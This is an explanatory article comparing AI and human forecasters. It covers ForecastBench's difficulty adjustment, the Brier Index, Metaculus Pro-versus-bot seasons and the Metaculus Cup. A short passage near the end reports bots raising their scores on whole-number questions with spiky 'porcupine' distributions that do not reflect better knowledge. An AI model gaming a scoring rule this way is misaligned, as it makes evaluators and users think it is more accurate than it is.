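The simplest correction is to assign a substitute score to each question a forecaster did not answer. If the tester uses 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast, Dana's average becomes 0.158 and Fay's 0.278, while Eli's stays at 0.225. Dana still comes first, because a 50% forecast would have beaten Eli's forecasts on questions 3 and 4. This substitute is harsh when the unanswered question was easy and generous when the outcome surprised everyone.

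The tester could instead give each skipped question the average score of the people who answered it. Fay then comes first with 0.175, followed by Dana with 0.215 and Eli with 0.225. Dana is still ahead of Eli, who beat her twice. This method assumes that Dana would have done as well as the others on the questions she skipped. Metaculus makes the same assumption when it gives an unanswered tournament question a Peer score of 0.

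ForecastBench, which tests AI models on open questions, originally replaced a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast if the question came from a forecasting site, and with 50% if it came from a dataset. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the crowd's forecast might seem too generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage just by copying it from the websites. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, that every missing forecast now counts as 50% and that a model has to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. This leaves so few gaps that the choice of substitute hardly matters.

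### Comparing pairs on shared questions

A tester can also compare two forecasters only on the questions that both answered. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected dozens of research teams' weekly forecasts of deaths, but many forecasts were missing because teams joined late or skipped some states. Comparing teams on all their forecasts would have made a team that joined after a surge look better than one that had to forecast it.

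For every pair of models, the Hub's evaluators divided one model's average error by the other's, using only the forecasts that both had made. They combined each model's ratios with a geometric mean, so that having twice the error of one model and half the error of another cancels out. They then divided by the result for a simple baseline model, which predicted that deaths would stay at their latest level. A model with a result below 1 beat the baseline. The evaluators included only models that had submitted forecasts for most of the period.

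In the example, Dana's average score on the questions she shared with Eli is 2.6 times his, and Fay's is 0.72 times his, which gives the order Fay, Eli, Dana. If the tester required everyone to answer three of the four questions, only Eli would be left. A high minimum excludes newcomers, while a low one allows comparisons based on a few shared questions. The method also assumes that two forecasters' relative performance would be the same on the questions they don't share.

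### Estimating difficulty and skill together

The third approach is to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from everyone's score. Difficulty can be estimated from the average score of the people who answered, but that average also depends on how skilled they were. If the tester subtracted these averages in the example, Dana and Eli would tie. Questions 3 and 4 would look easier than they were because Fay, the strongest forecaster, answered them.

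The solution is to estimate the questions' difficulty and the forecasters' skill at the same time. A common method, which statisticians call two-way fixed effects, assumes that

score = difficulty of the question + effect of the forecaster + luck.

The calculation for the example can be done by hand, because Eli answered everything:

1. Compare the others with Eli. Dana scored 0.03 and 0.05 worse than he did, so her effect is +0.04. Fay scored 0.11 and 0.13 better, so her effect is −0.12. Eli's is 0.
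2. Subtract each forecaster's effect from their scores, and average what remains on each question. On question 1, Dana's 0.04 becomes 0.00 and Eli's stays at 0.01, so the difficulty is 0.005. The other three difficulties are 0.045, 0.365 and 0.485, and the mean of all four is 0.225.
3. Adjust each score by subtracting the question's difficulty and adding the mean difficulty. Dana gets 0.04 − 0.005 + 0.225 = 0.260 on question 1 and 0.270 on question 2, for an average of 0.265.

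| Method | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.065 | 0.225 | 0.305 |
| Gaps filled with a 50% forecast | 0.158 | 0.225 | 0.278 |
| Gaps filled with the others' average score | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Difficulty adjustment | 0.265 | 0.225 | 0.105 |

The adjustment completely reverses the raw ranking. It also puts Fay 0.16 ahead of Dana, although they never answered the same question.

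That estimate depends on Eli being equally good throughout. Suppose he is a language model whose training data is going out of date, and he answered questions 3 and 4 a year after the others. His poor scores on them would partly reflect his outdated training data, but the method would attribute them to the questions' difficulty and give Fay too much credit. ForecastBench reduces this problem by excluding a model from its difficulty estimates once the model is more than a year past its training cut-off.

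The method also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question. It predicts that Fay would have scored −0.115 on question 1, but a Brier score can't be below 0. With so few questions, luck can also be mistaken for skill. If Fay had known nothing and said 50% on both of her questions, her adjusted score would have been 0.05, which is better than her actual one.

Item response models, first developed for school exams, allow questions to differ in more ways. The model in the slides *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* gives each question a bias, a difficulty, and a measure of how sharply it separates good forecasters from poor ones. The estimates were reasonably stable when people answered the same questions a month apart. Estimating sharpness took more data than estimating the other two, so the researchers fixed it at 1 for that test. More flexible models generally need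 more forecasters per question.

### How ForecastBench works

The best-known use of difficulty adjustment in AI forecasting is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In its first rounds, half of the 1,000 questions combined two simpler ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes rounds of 500 questions, all yes-or-no and still issued every two weeks.

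Half the questions in each round are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data on conflicts, the economy, share prices and facts in Wikipedia. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date from a week to ten years ahead.

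Each type of question counts for half of the overall score. ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard lets developers use any tools and gives models the market price for each market question. A separate Baseline leaderboard tests models without tools or prices. New entrants appear after 50 days, because the researchers found that estimating accuracy reliably takes about that long.

The formula for the adjusted score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also uses to test a forecasting system, is the one from the worked example:

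adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + mean difficulty.

For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with two-way fixed effects. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, it uses the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If that price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. Two entrants who answered different market questions are therefore compared through the market, as Dana and Fay were through Eli.

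### The superforecasters' answers from 2024

The human scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, when members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions given to the AI models. On these questions, Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The public's median forecast scored 0.121, and the best model scored 0.122.

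Unlike this direct comparison, later ones were indirect because the superforecasters didn't answer any more questions. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison was extrapolated entirely through other models.

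Many of the 2024 questions are still open. By August 2026, according to Dominus, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved, along with 521 dataset questions. The human set had only 200 questions in total, so those 521 must include the same question at several dates, and they probably amount to far fewer independent questions. The 57 market questions count for half of the overall score.

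### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute changed the scale on its leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. The superforecasters' adjusted Brier score at the time, 0.086, became 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9. A forecaster who always gives the actual outcome a probability of 70.6% would have an index of 70.6, so the index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

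The post claimed that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that it isn't, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed. On a single question, the index is the probability given to what happened, which rewards exaggeration. But the leaderboard takes the square root only after averaging many scores, so the incentive to exaggerate is very small. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score it comes from.

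The change did affect predictions about when AI would catch up. The institute extended past progress in a straight line until it met the superforecasters' score, which gave a date of March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the index. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, and the researchers had no strong evidence for preferring either.

### The July 2026 parity result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models.

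The institute used bootstrapping to test whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first identified AI system to do so. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Entrants join that leaderboard after about ten days, when only their one-week forecasts can have resolved, so it is weak evidence of accuracy over longer horizons.

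There may have been too few questions to tell the forecasters apart. The institute acknowledged that many of the 95% intervals overlapped substantially, and said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Dominus's figures, as of August 11, 2026, show how uncertain the comparison is. They are Brier scores on market questions relative to the market price, so a negative number means better than the market.

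| | Score relative to the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047. They answered different questions, so if their errors are independent, the standard error of the lead is about 0.012. The 95% interval then runs from a superforecaster lead of about 0.020 to a Cassi lead of about 0.029. A superforecaster lead of 0.020 would put them as far ahead of Cassi on market questions as they were of GPT-4.5 overall in October 2025.

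The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace much of this extrapolation with a direct comparison. On November 19, Alexander still cited the July post when he wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans, but the post supports only the claim that they equal them.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published its main objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* in April 2026, before the parity result. One is that the comparison is partly extrapolated, which the institute agrees makes it less reliable as time passes. The institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

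This is good evidence that the adjustment beats the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about a two-year gap, because models change over two years in ways that a simulation may miss. This problem affects the market questions less, since their difficulty is estimated from the market price rather than from a chain of models.

Good Judgment also objects that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and how the templates work. The superforecasters saw these questions for the first time in 2024, while a developer in 2026 can build a tool for each data source. The developer still can't know the outcomes, so a system that does well has learned to forecast these series. But its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in the autumn.

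A third objection is that the superforecasters in 2024 had many questions and little time, besides working mostly alone. Good Judgment believes that the researchers assigned three superforecasters to each question and that about eight answered on average. Its own basic projects use at least 16 per question. The 2024 scores are therefore probably worse than a full team would achieve, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

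The design also favours the humans by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A commenter noted this on the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The criticism was fair when GPT-4.5 was the leading model, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

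Good Judgment prefers a test in which people and AI forecast the same questions at the same time, under the same rules and with the same information, as it explains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. It has invited AI companies to take part in such a test.

### Comparing entrants with the market price

Several models partly copied the market prices that ForecastBench gave them. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Its forecasts matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

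ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the entrant's, then adds back the mean difficulty. Dominus worked out that someone who submits the market price on the due date scores exactly 0 before that last step. Anyone with a positive score at that stage has done worse than the market. Dominus calls the point on the Brier Index that corresponds to 0 the copier line.

After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market convincingly, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

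Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their results in earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system for ranking highest on much of the same data. The system's score therefore probably includes some of the luck that helps any winner.

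The test compares the 442 entries with a newer price than the one they were shown, so Dominus's description of them as worse than the displayed price also needs correcting. ForecastBench's prompts contain the price from ten days before the due date, while its difficulty estimates use the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions for which both are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant who copied the displayed price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the newer price, and some of the 442 may have done little else. The institute uses the newer price because entrants with web access could have looked it up.

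Dominus also calculates a line for the displayed price. On August 11 that line was at 70.9 on the Brier Index, and the line for the newer price was at 72.3. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below the lower line and 239 were at or below the higher one. This is a count without a significance test, but it supports the main point that most entrants would have done better by copying the market price. Under ForecastBench's original rule for missing forecasts, a model that left every market question blank would have matched the higher line and scored at least as well as 88% of the entries.

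The institute runs ForecastBench's own models on the same questions with and without the market price. On market questions, their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they would have done better by repeating it unchanged.

A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a model copied it. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some referred to them in their written reasons. On the 57 questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, so they improved on the market price.

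The market may not be an equally good reference on all questions. Dominus found that the average entrant did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%. An entrant whose questions had prices closer to 50% could therefore get a better adjusted score without being more skilled. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions had a tiny effect, changing their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

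### Why the index moves when the forecasts don't

Comparing Brier Index values from different dates is misleading. To calculate the index for market questions, ForecastBench adds the mean difficulty of all its market questions to an entrant's score before taking the square root. That mean changes as more questions resolve. Dominus estimates that it rose by 37% between April and August 2026.

| | April 9 | August 10 |
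|---|---|---|
| Mean difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters lost 4.7 points without changing any forecasts. Their lead over a copier also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the square root compresses differences between larger numbers. In April, Good Judgment emphasized the superforecasters' market score of 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August, they scored 75.6 on the leaderboard and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Someone comparing the two dates might think that the superforecasters had become much worse and that AI had barely improved.

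Comparisons on a single date are safe because every entrant's score includes the same mean. For comparisons over time, Dominus recommends reporting the score relative to the market. This relative score stays fixed once an entrant's questions have resolved. *Beyond Brier* points out that subtracting the market's score from everyone's result on a question changes the level of the scores but not their order.

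### The FutureEval model leaderboard

Metaculus compares AI models over time without estimating how hard the questions were. For its FutureEval leaderboard, it runs all the major models on most of its open questions, with the same simple prompt and usually the same news search service. It then compares the models in pairs with head-to-head scores, which cancel out most of a question's difficulty.

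Metaculus turns these comparisons into one skill score per model and sets the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0. Models from different seasons can be compared because other models answered questions alongside both, as Eli did with Dana and Fay. Suppose model A beat GPT-4o by 8 points on the questions they shared, and a newer model B beat A by 6. B's skill would then be about +14, even if B and GPT-4o never answered the same question. In practice, many such chains connect the models, so the result depends less on any one model.

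The leaderboard counts only forecasts from the first year after a model's first forecast, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages. Without this limit, a newer model could gain a large lead over an old one just because the old one's training data was out of date. But with the limit, two models released more than a year apart have to be compared through at least one other model, and each extra link adds uncertainty. If two links each have a standard error of 2 points, the combined comparison has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

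The choice of GPT-4o as the zero point is arbitrary but harmless. Unlike a change in ForecastBench's mean difficulty, moving the zero point would add the same number to every score and leave the gaps between scores unchanged.

In June 2026, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model with a score of 19.5, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1. A score of 19.5 means that Claude Opus 4.5 typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than GPT-4o would have. The human baselines were higher, apparently 36.0 for the Pros and 22.4 for the Community Prediction.

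The Pros' lead of more than 16 points over the best model on the leaderboard isn't directly comparable with the 0.26-point lead Wilson found in the summer 2026 bot tournaments. The leaderboard tests models with a simple prompt, while the tournament comparison combined the ten best bots, many of which did elaborate custom research. The models on the June list also dated from 2025. Metaculus calculates the human baselines from all the questions that people and bots have both answered since its first model started, so they cover a much longer period than any single model's score.

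## AI and human forecasters on the same questions

When people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, their forecasts can be compared without estimating how hard the questions were. Since summer 2024, Metaculus has run six seasons that each compared ten Pros with the leading entrants in its bot tournament.

### How the comparison works

Each week, Metaculus randomly draws some of the upcoming bot questions, with a few constraints to spread out the work, and gives them to the Pros too. In spring 2026 the Pros got about a third of the tournament's questions. The random draw prevents anyone from picking questions that suit one side. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots could answer only in the last hour and a half. Only forecasts standing when the question closes are scored, so both sides could use the same news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

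Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one. For a binary question it takes the median. For a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%, and for a numeric question it averages the distributions. The bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the Pros' median is 62% and the bots' is 55%, the bots score −12.0 if the event happens and +16.9 if it doesn't. A negative average means that the bots did worse.

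The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. Metaculus compares this selection to a qualifying tournament, since the Pros were also chosen for their earlier results.

Metaculus chooses the Pros before the season, based on their past records, but it chooses the bots afterwards, based on their results on questions asked in the same months. A bot that happens to suit one season's news may qualify for that reason and then get questions about similar news in the set it shares with the Pros. The comparison therefore measures the season's best bots, a slightly better team than anyone could have hired at the start.

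### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Season | Bot team's average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros led in every season, and in three of the first four their lead was unlikely to be due to luck. The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported.

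The gap between the bots and the Pros seemed to widen during the first year, though the intervals overlap so much that it may not have changed. Metaculus offered two explanations for a real change. The 2024 questions were all binary, and bots did badly on the multiple-choice and numeric questions that Metaculus added in 2025. The Pros may also have improved with practice. They had better AI tools for research, but those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods had helped more.

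The bots were probably improving too. A simple bot that Metaculus enters, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, came 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Its setup changed a little over the year, and ranks are a rough measure when bot makers join and leave, but such a steep fall suggests that the other bots got better. A head-to-head score measures only the difference between the bot and human teams, so the bots could improve all year and still fall further behind.

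The bots then gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. That is about four standard errors, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. A change in the mix of questions explains little of the gain. In 2025 the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, averaging −32.9, and these fell from 17 of 93 questions to 9 of 99. But if the 2025 questions had been divided among the three types as in spring 2026, the bots would still have averaged about −18.7.

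Newer models and better software around them are more likely causes. Three of the ten bots on the 2025 bot team were Metaculus' own, which ran one simple prompt. In spring 2026 none of its bots reached the top ten. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the five best custom-built bots of autumn 2025 beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question.

From spring to summer 2026 the bots' score rose by only another point. If the bots' underlying performance had not changed, a difference at least that large would appear by chance 78% of the time.

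### What "not significantly different" means

In both 2026 seasons, the difference between the teams was not statistically significant, meaning that two equally good teams could easily have produced such a gap. The teams may still differ in skill, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the spring result as a tie.

The summer p-value does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. A test with very few questions often gives a high p-value too, because almost any gap could be luck.

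The two seasons' published p-values also aren't directly comparable, because the spring value of 0.247 is one-sided (testing only for a Pro lead) and the summer value of 0.935 is two-sided (testing for a lead by either side). The two-sided spring value would be about 0.49, so comparing 0.247 with 0.935 makes the teams seem to have drawn closer than they did.

If the Pro team gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the summer interval is consistent with the bot team having given it anywhere from about 47% to 53%. Both 2026 intervals exclude the first season's gap of 11.3 points, so the Pros' advantage has shrunk, though it may not have disappeared.

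To claim that two teams are equally good for practical purposes, a tester has to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the gap lies within it. Testers usually check whether a 90% interval for the gap fits entirely inside the margin. If the margin is 5 points in either direction, the spring interval, about −4.3 to 1.8, fits. The summer interval, about −5.6 to 5.0, just misses because the scores varied more in summer, even though the measured gap was smaller.

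Averaging both seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimated gap of about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1, assuming the true gap was the same in both. This is good evidence that the teams were within 5 points of each other, though it would be better if someone had announced the 5-point margin before seeing the scores.

A gap near zero is consistent with two different predictions. Astral Codex Ten quotes the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think trained people are already close to the limit because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. If they are right, the gap should stay near zero, but if the trend of the past year continues, the bots should soon be well ahead. A 10-point lead for the bots would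 be clear within a season or two, at least for Metaculus's mix of topics, but a 1-point lead would not.

### Individual Pros and individual bots

Metaculus also ranks each Pro and each bot individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. Nine did in spring 2026 and only four in summer 2026, although Pros still took six of the top ten places.

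These rankings show a larger lead for the Pros than the team scores do. In spring, the ten Pros averaged a Peer score of about +22.6 and the ten highest-ranked bots about +17.3. The gap was about 5 points per question, even though those bots were picked with hindsight. The Pro team beat the bot team by only 1.25.

The likely reason is that combining forecasts helped the bots more, because they worked separately. Taking the median reduces errors that the forecasters don't share. The Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, so each Pro's forecast probably already contained much of what the others knew.

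The finding that nine of ten Pros beat every bot compares bots working alone with people who each had nine expert colleagues. A Pro working alone might have scored lower. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, mainly because luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place in a ranking of many individuals. That risk was higher in summer, with 274 bots, than in spring, with 173.

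### How many bots to combine

The bots' score against the Pros depends on how many bots are on the team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among these teams were small enough to be luck. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty.

In summer, the ten-bot team scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the all-bot team typically gave it about 44%. That team's forecast is a median, which counts every bot equally, so the ten best make up less than 4% of the forecasts. The weaker bots' errors would matter less if they cancelled out, but many bots use the same models and read the same news, so they are likely to make similar errors.

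A reader could use these two numbers to argue either that AI has caught up with the Pros or that it is far behind. It is fairer to compare ten selected people with ten selected bots than with all 274. The full set of bots would be better compared with a crowd that includes both weak and strong forecasters, such as the Community Prediction.

For someone who plans to use a single bot, the estimate for the top bot alone is more relevant than the team score, and it is further from the Pros' score.

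### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup is the best-known contest in which people and bots compete as individuals. Its questions cover subjects such as an election in Nepal or a possible US attack on Iran. Mantic's bot came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that autumn. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third.

In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. On August 20, de Neufville reported a bot in first place and people in second and third. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that bots finished the season in the top two places. No AI had won the Cup before.

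Since people were second and third on August 20, at least one bot must have overtaken both of them after that date. The closest bot was cassi, which was 64 points behind the leading person, benshindel, and 31 behind Hippopotamus_bartholomeus. One or two late questions could have decided the order. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 50% for the whole time a question is open, and the event happens, the gap between them changes by 59 points.

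A bot's victory is weaker evidence than a team result, because someone has to win. Suppose a Cup's serious contenders are 10 people and 10 bots, all equally skilled. A bot would win half the time, and bots would take both of the top two places 24% of the time. With 15 people and 5 bots, these chances would be 25% and 5%. The summer result therefore fits equally well whether the bots are as good as the best people or better. The run of eighth, fourth, third and first place is more convincing than the win alone, because the bots would have had to get luckier each season.

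De Neufville writes that Cup placings are closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head tests. Alexander cited both the Cup and ForecastBench when he wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people, but both are much better evidence for "equal" than for "beat".

### Choosing the human comparison group

The same bot can seem excellent or ordinary depending on which people it is compared with. In the Cup, Metaculus' own bot ranks near the top of the whole field but only around the middle or lower among committed entrants (those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions). *AI forecasting in 2026* lists its rankings for three seasons.

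| Cup | Bot's place | Among all entrants | Among those who answered over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | of 551 (top 7%) | of 51 (top 73%) |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | of 539 (top 4%) | of 42 (top 55%) |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | of 1,130 (top 3%) | of 54 (top 61%) |

The spring 2026 result shows how a percentage can improve by itself. The bot finished ten places lower than in autumn, but its standing among all entrants rose from the top 4% to the top 3%. The number of entrants had doubled, while the number of committed ones had grown only from 42 to 54. Among committed forecasters the bot's standing fell slightly. (The spring bot also used a different model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

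The committed group has its own bias, because people who start badly may give up. Those who remain are probably better than a random sample of people who tried. Metaculus mentions that some bot makers also drop out after a bad start. An organizer could avoid this bias by recruiting people in advance and paying them to answer every question, as Metaculus does with the Pros.

The results differ for other groups of human forecasters. On ForecastBench, the public's median forecast once ranked second but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, so AI systems had passed the general public well before any bot won a Cup. The Community Prediction is much harder to beat than a typical user. It has ranked in the top ten on Metaculus over every two-year period since 2016.

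Metaculus selects its Pros for explaining their reasoning clearly as well as for their records, so they are not simply the ten most accurate people on the site. Some excellent forecasters who never write down their reasons may be missing. This slightly weakens the claim that the bots are being compared with the best people, though the Pros' results leave little doubt that they are very good.

The right human comparison group depends on what a bot would replace. A newspaper whose readers would otherwise guess can compare the bot with the public. A ministry that already employs skilled analysts should compare it with committed forecasters, and a bank that hires superforecasters should compare it with superforecasters.

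Scores measured against different groups also can't be compared. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring bot tournament, averaged +18.9 against other bots, and the Community Prediction averages +14.8 against Metaculus users, so these numbers don't show which is more accurate.

### Why Cup and team results can differ

The Pro comparison and the Cup differ in several ways at once.

| | Pro comparison, spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup |
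|---|---|---|
| People | Ten paid Pros | Anyone who enters |
| Main result | One team's median against the other's | Ranking of individuals |
| Questions | 99 | About 50 |
| What bots can see | None of the Pros' forecasts | The Community Prediction, after a hidden period |
| Revising a forecast | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Prizes | $50,000 for bot makers | $5,000, for people only (autumn 2026) |

Ranking individual forecasters and comparing group medians can give opposite results on the same forecasts. Suppose three Pros discuss a question and all settle on 70%, while three bots working separately produce forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90%.

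| | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual | The 90% bot | The 50% bot |
| Average bot against a Pro | −2.8 | −19.6 |
| Bot team's median against the Pro team's | 0 | 0 |

A bot comes first whatever happens, the average bot does worse than the Pros, and the two teams tie. Someone could report any of these as the result of the match. Over many questions, the same bot would not keep getting lucky, and the advantage of scattered forecasts would shrink. Some of that advantage remains over fifty questions, especially with many bots. This may be one reason bots could win the summer Cup while the Pro team stayed marginally ahead that season.

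The rewards for revising forecasts, discussed earlier, also help bots in the Cup. Prizes should help human forecasters instead, since only people can win money there, but the pool is small. The startups that enter probably care more about publicity, and a person with a good job may not think a share of $5,000 is worth a summer of checking the news.

In its autumn Cup, Metaculus (2026) has set the Community Prediction against a single guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, and promised to add $2,500 to the pool if the crowd wins. A win for the crowd would be weak evidence about Llaneras's skill, since crowds usually beat individuals. For the same reason, it makes sense to compare a team of ten bots with one person only when deciding which of them a client should use.

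### Unequal conditions

A fair comparison between AI and human forecasters also needs rules on the kinds of question, the tools each side may use and the form each side's forecasts must take.

In spring 2026, the bots scored −2.51 against the Pros on binary questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions, and Metaculus gives these differences little credence. If they are real, a contest's mix of question types could favour either side. In July, Astral Codex Ten similarly guessed that the bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

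The questions were also short-term, all resolving between January and May 2026, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2030. Good Judgment similarly objects that some ForecastBench questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered by looking up sports data. Good Judgment's clients bring problems for which there is little data, and a bot that matches people on the sports questions may not match them on those.

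The way forecasters enter their answers can also affect their scores. Some bot makers noticed that on questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, a bot could raise its score without being better informed by putting all its probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them. People enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus calls these spiky forecasts "porcupine" distributions. When it discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

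Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so a bot that submits one gets no score instead of a terrible one. The screen that people use doesn't allow such forecasts either, but bots are more likely to make this mistake.

The comparison is between people who can use AI and AI systems that people maintain. The Pros may use AI to do research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Makers can change their bots during the season, and 66% of the winning makers of autumn 2025 reviewed their bots' work by hand. To measure what the Pros add, a tester would need a third group, such as the same Pros without AI tools.

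### Equal effort or equal cost

Giving AI and human forecasters equal time is a poor way to make the comparison fair, because AI systems work so much faster that a half-hour limit would mostly test reading speed.

It is also unclear which hours to count. In the autumn 2025 survey, the makers of the ten best bots had spent from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work on them, and across all the makers there was almost no correlation between hours and score (0.08). Eighty hours of work on a bot comes to about 16 minutes per question if the bot answers 297 questions, and about half a minute if it answers 10,000. The Pros also spent years learning to forecast, and nobody counts that time as part of the work behind their answers.

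Costs are easier to compare. The best bots of autumn 2025 cost $1.40 per question, so a team of ten would cost $14. If a Pro spends half an hour on each question and is paid $50 an hour, ten Pros would cost $250 per question.

Limiting the Pros to $14 would pay for about 17 minutes of one forecaster's time, with no colleagues to consult. The bots would probably win easily, but they would no longer be competing against the team whose record makes the comparison interesting. Giving the bots $250 instead might change little. In autumn 2025, winning bots made about 28 calls to AI models per question and the others about 7, but in spring 2026 spending and score were only weakly related, and adding more than ten bots to a team made it worse.

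Comparing forecasters at equal cost is useful to a buyer, but it is a poor way to measure ability. To find out whether the best people can still forecast better than the best machines, a study should let each side work in its usual way and publish what each spent. Metaculus does something close to this, although it reports the three days a question is open to the Pros, not the hours they work on it.

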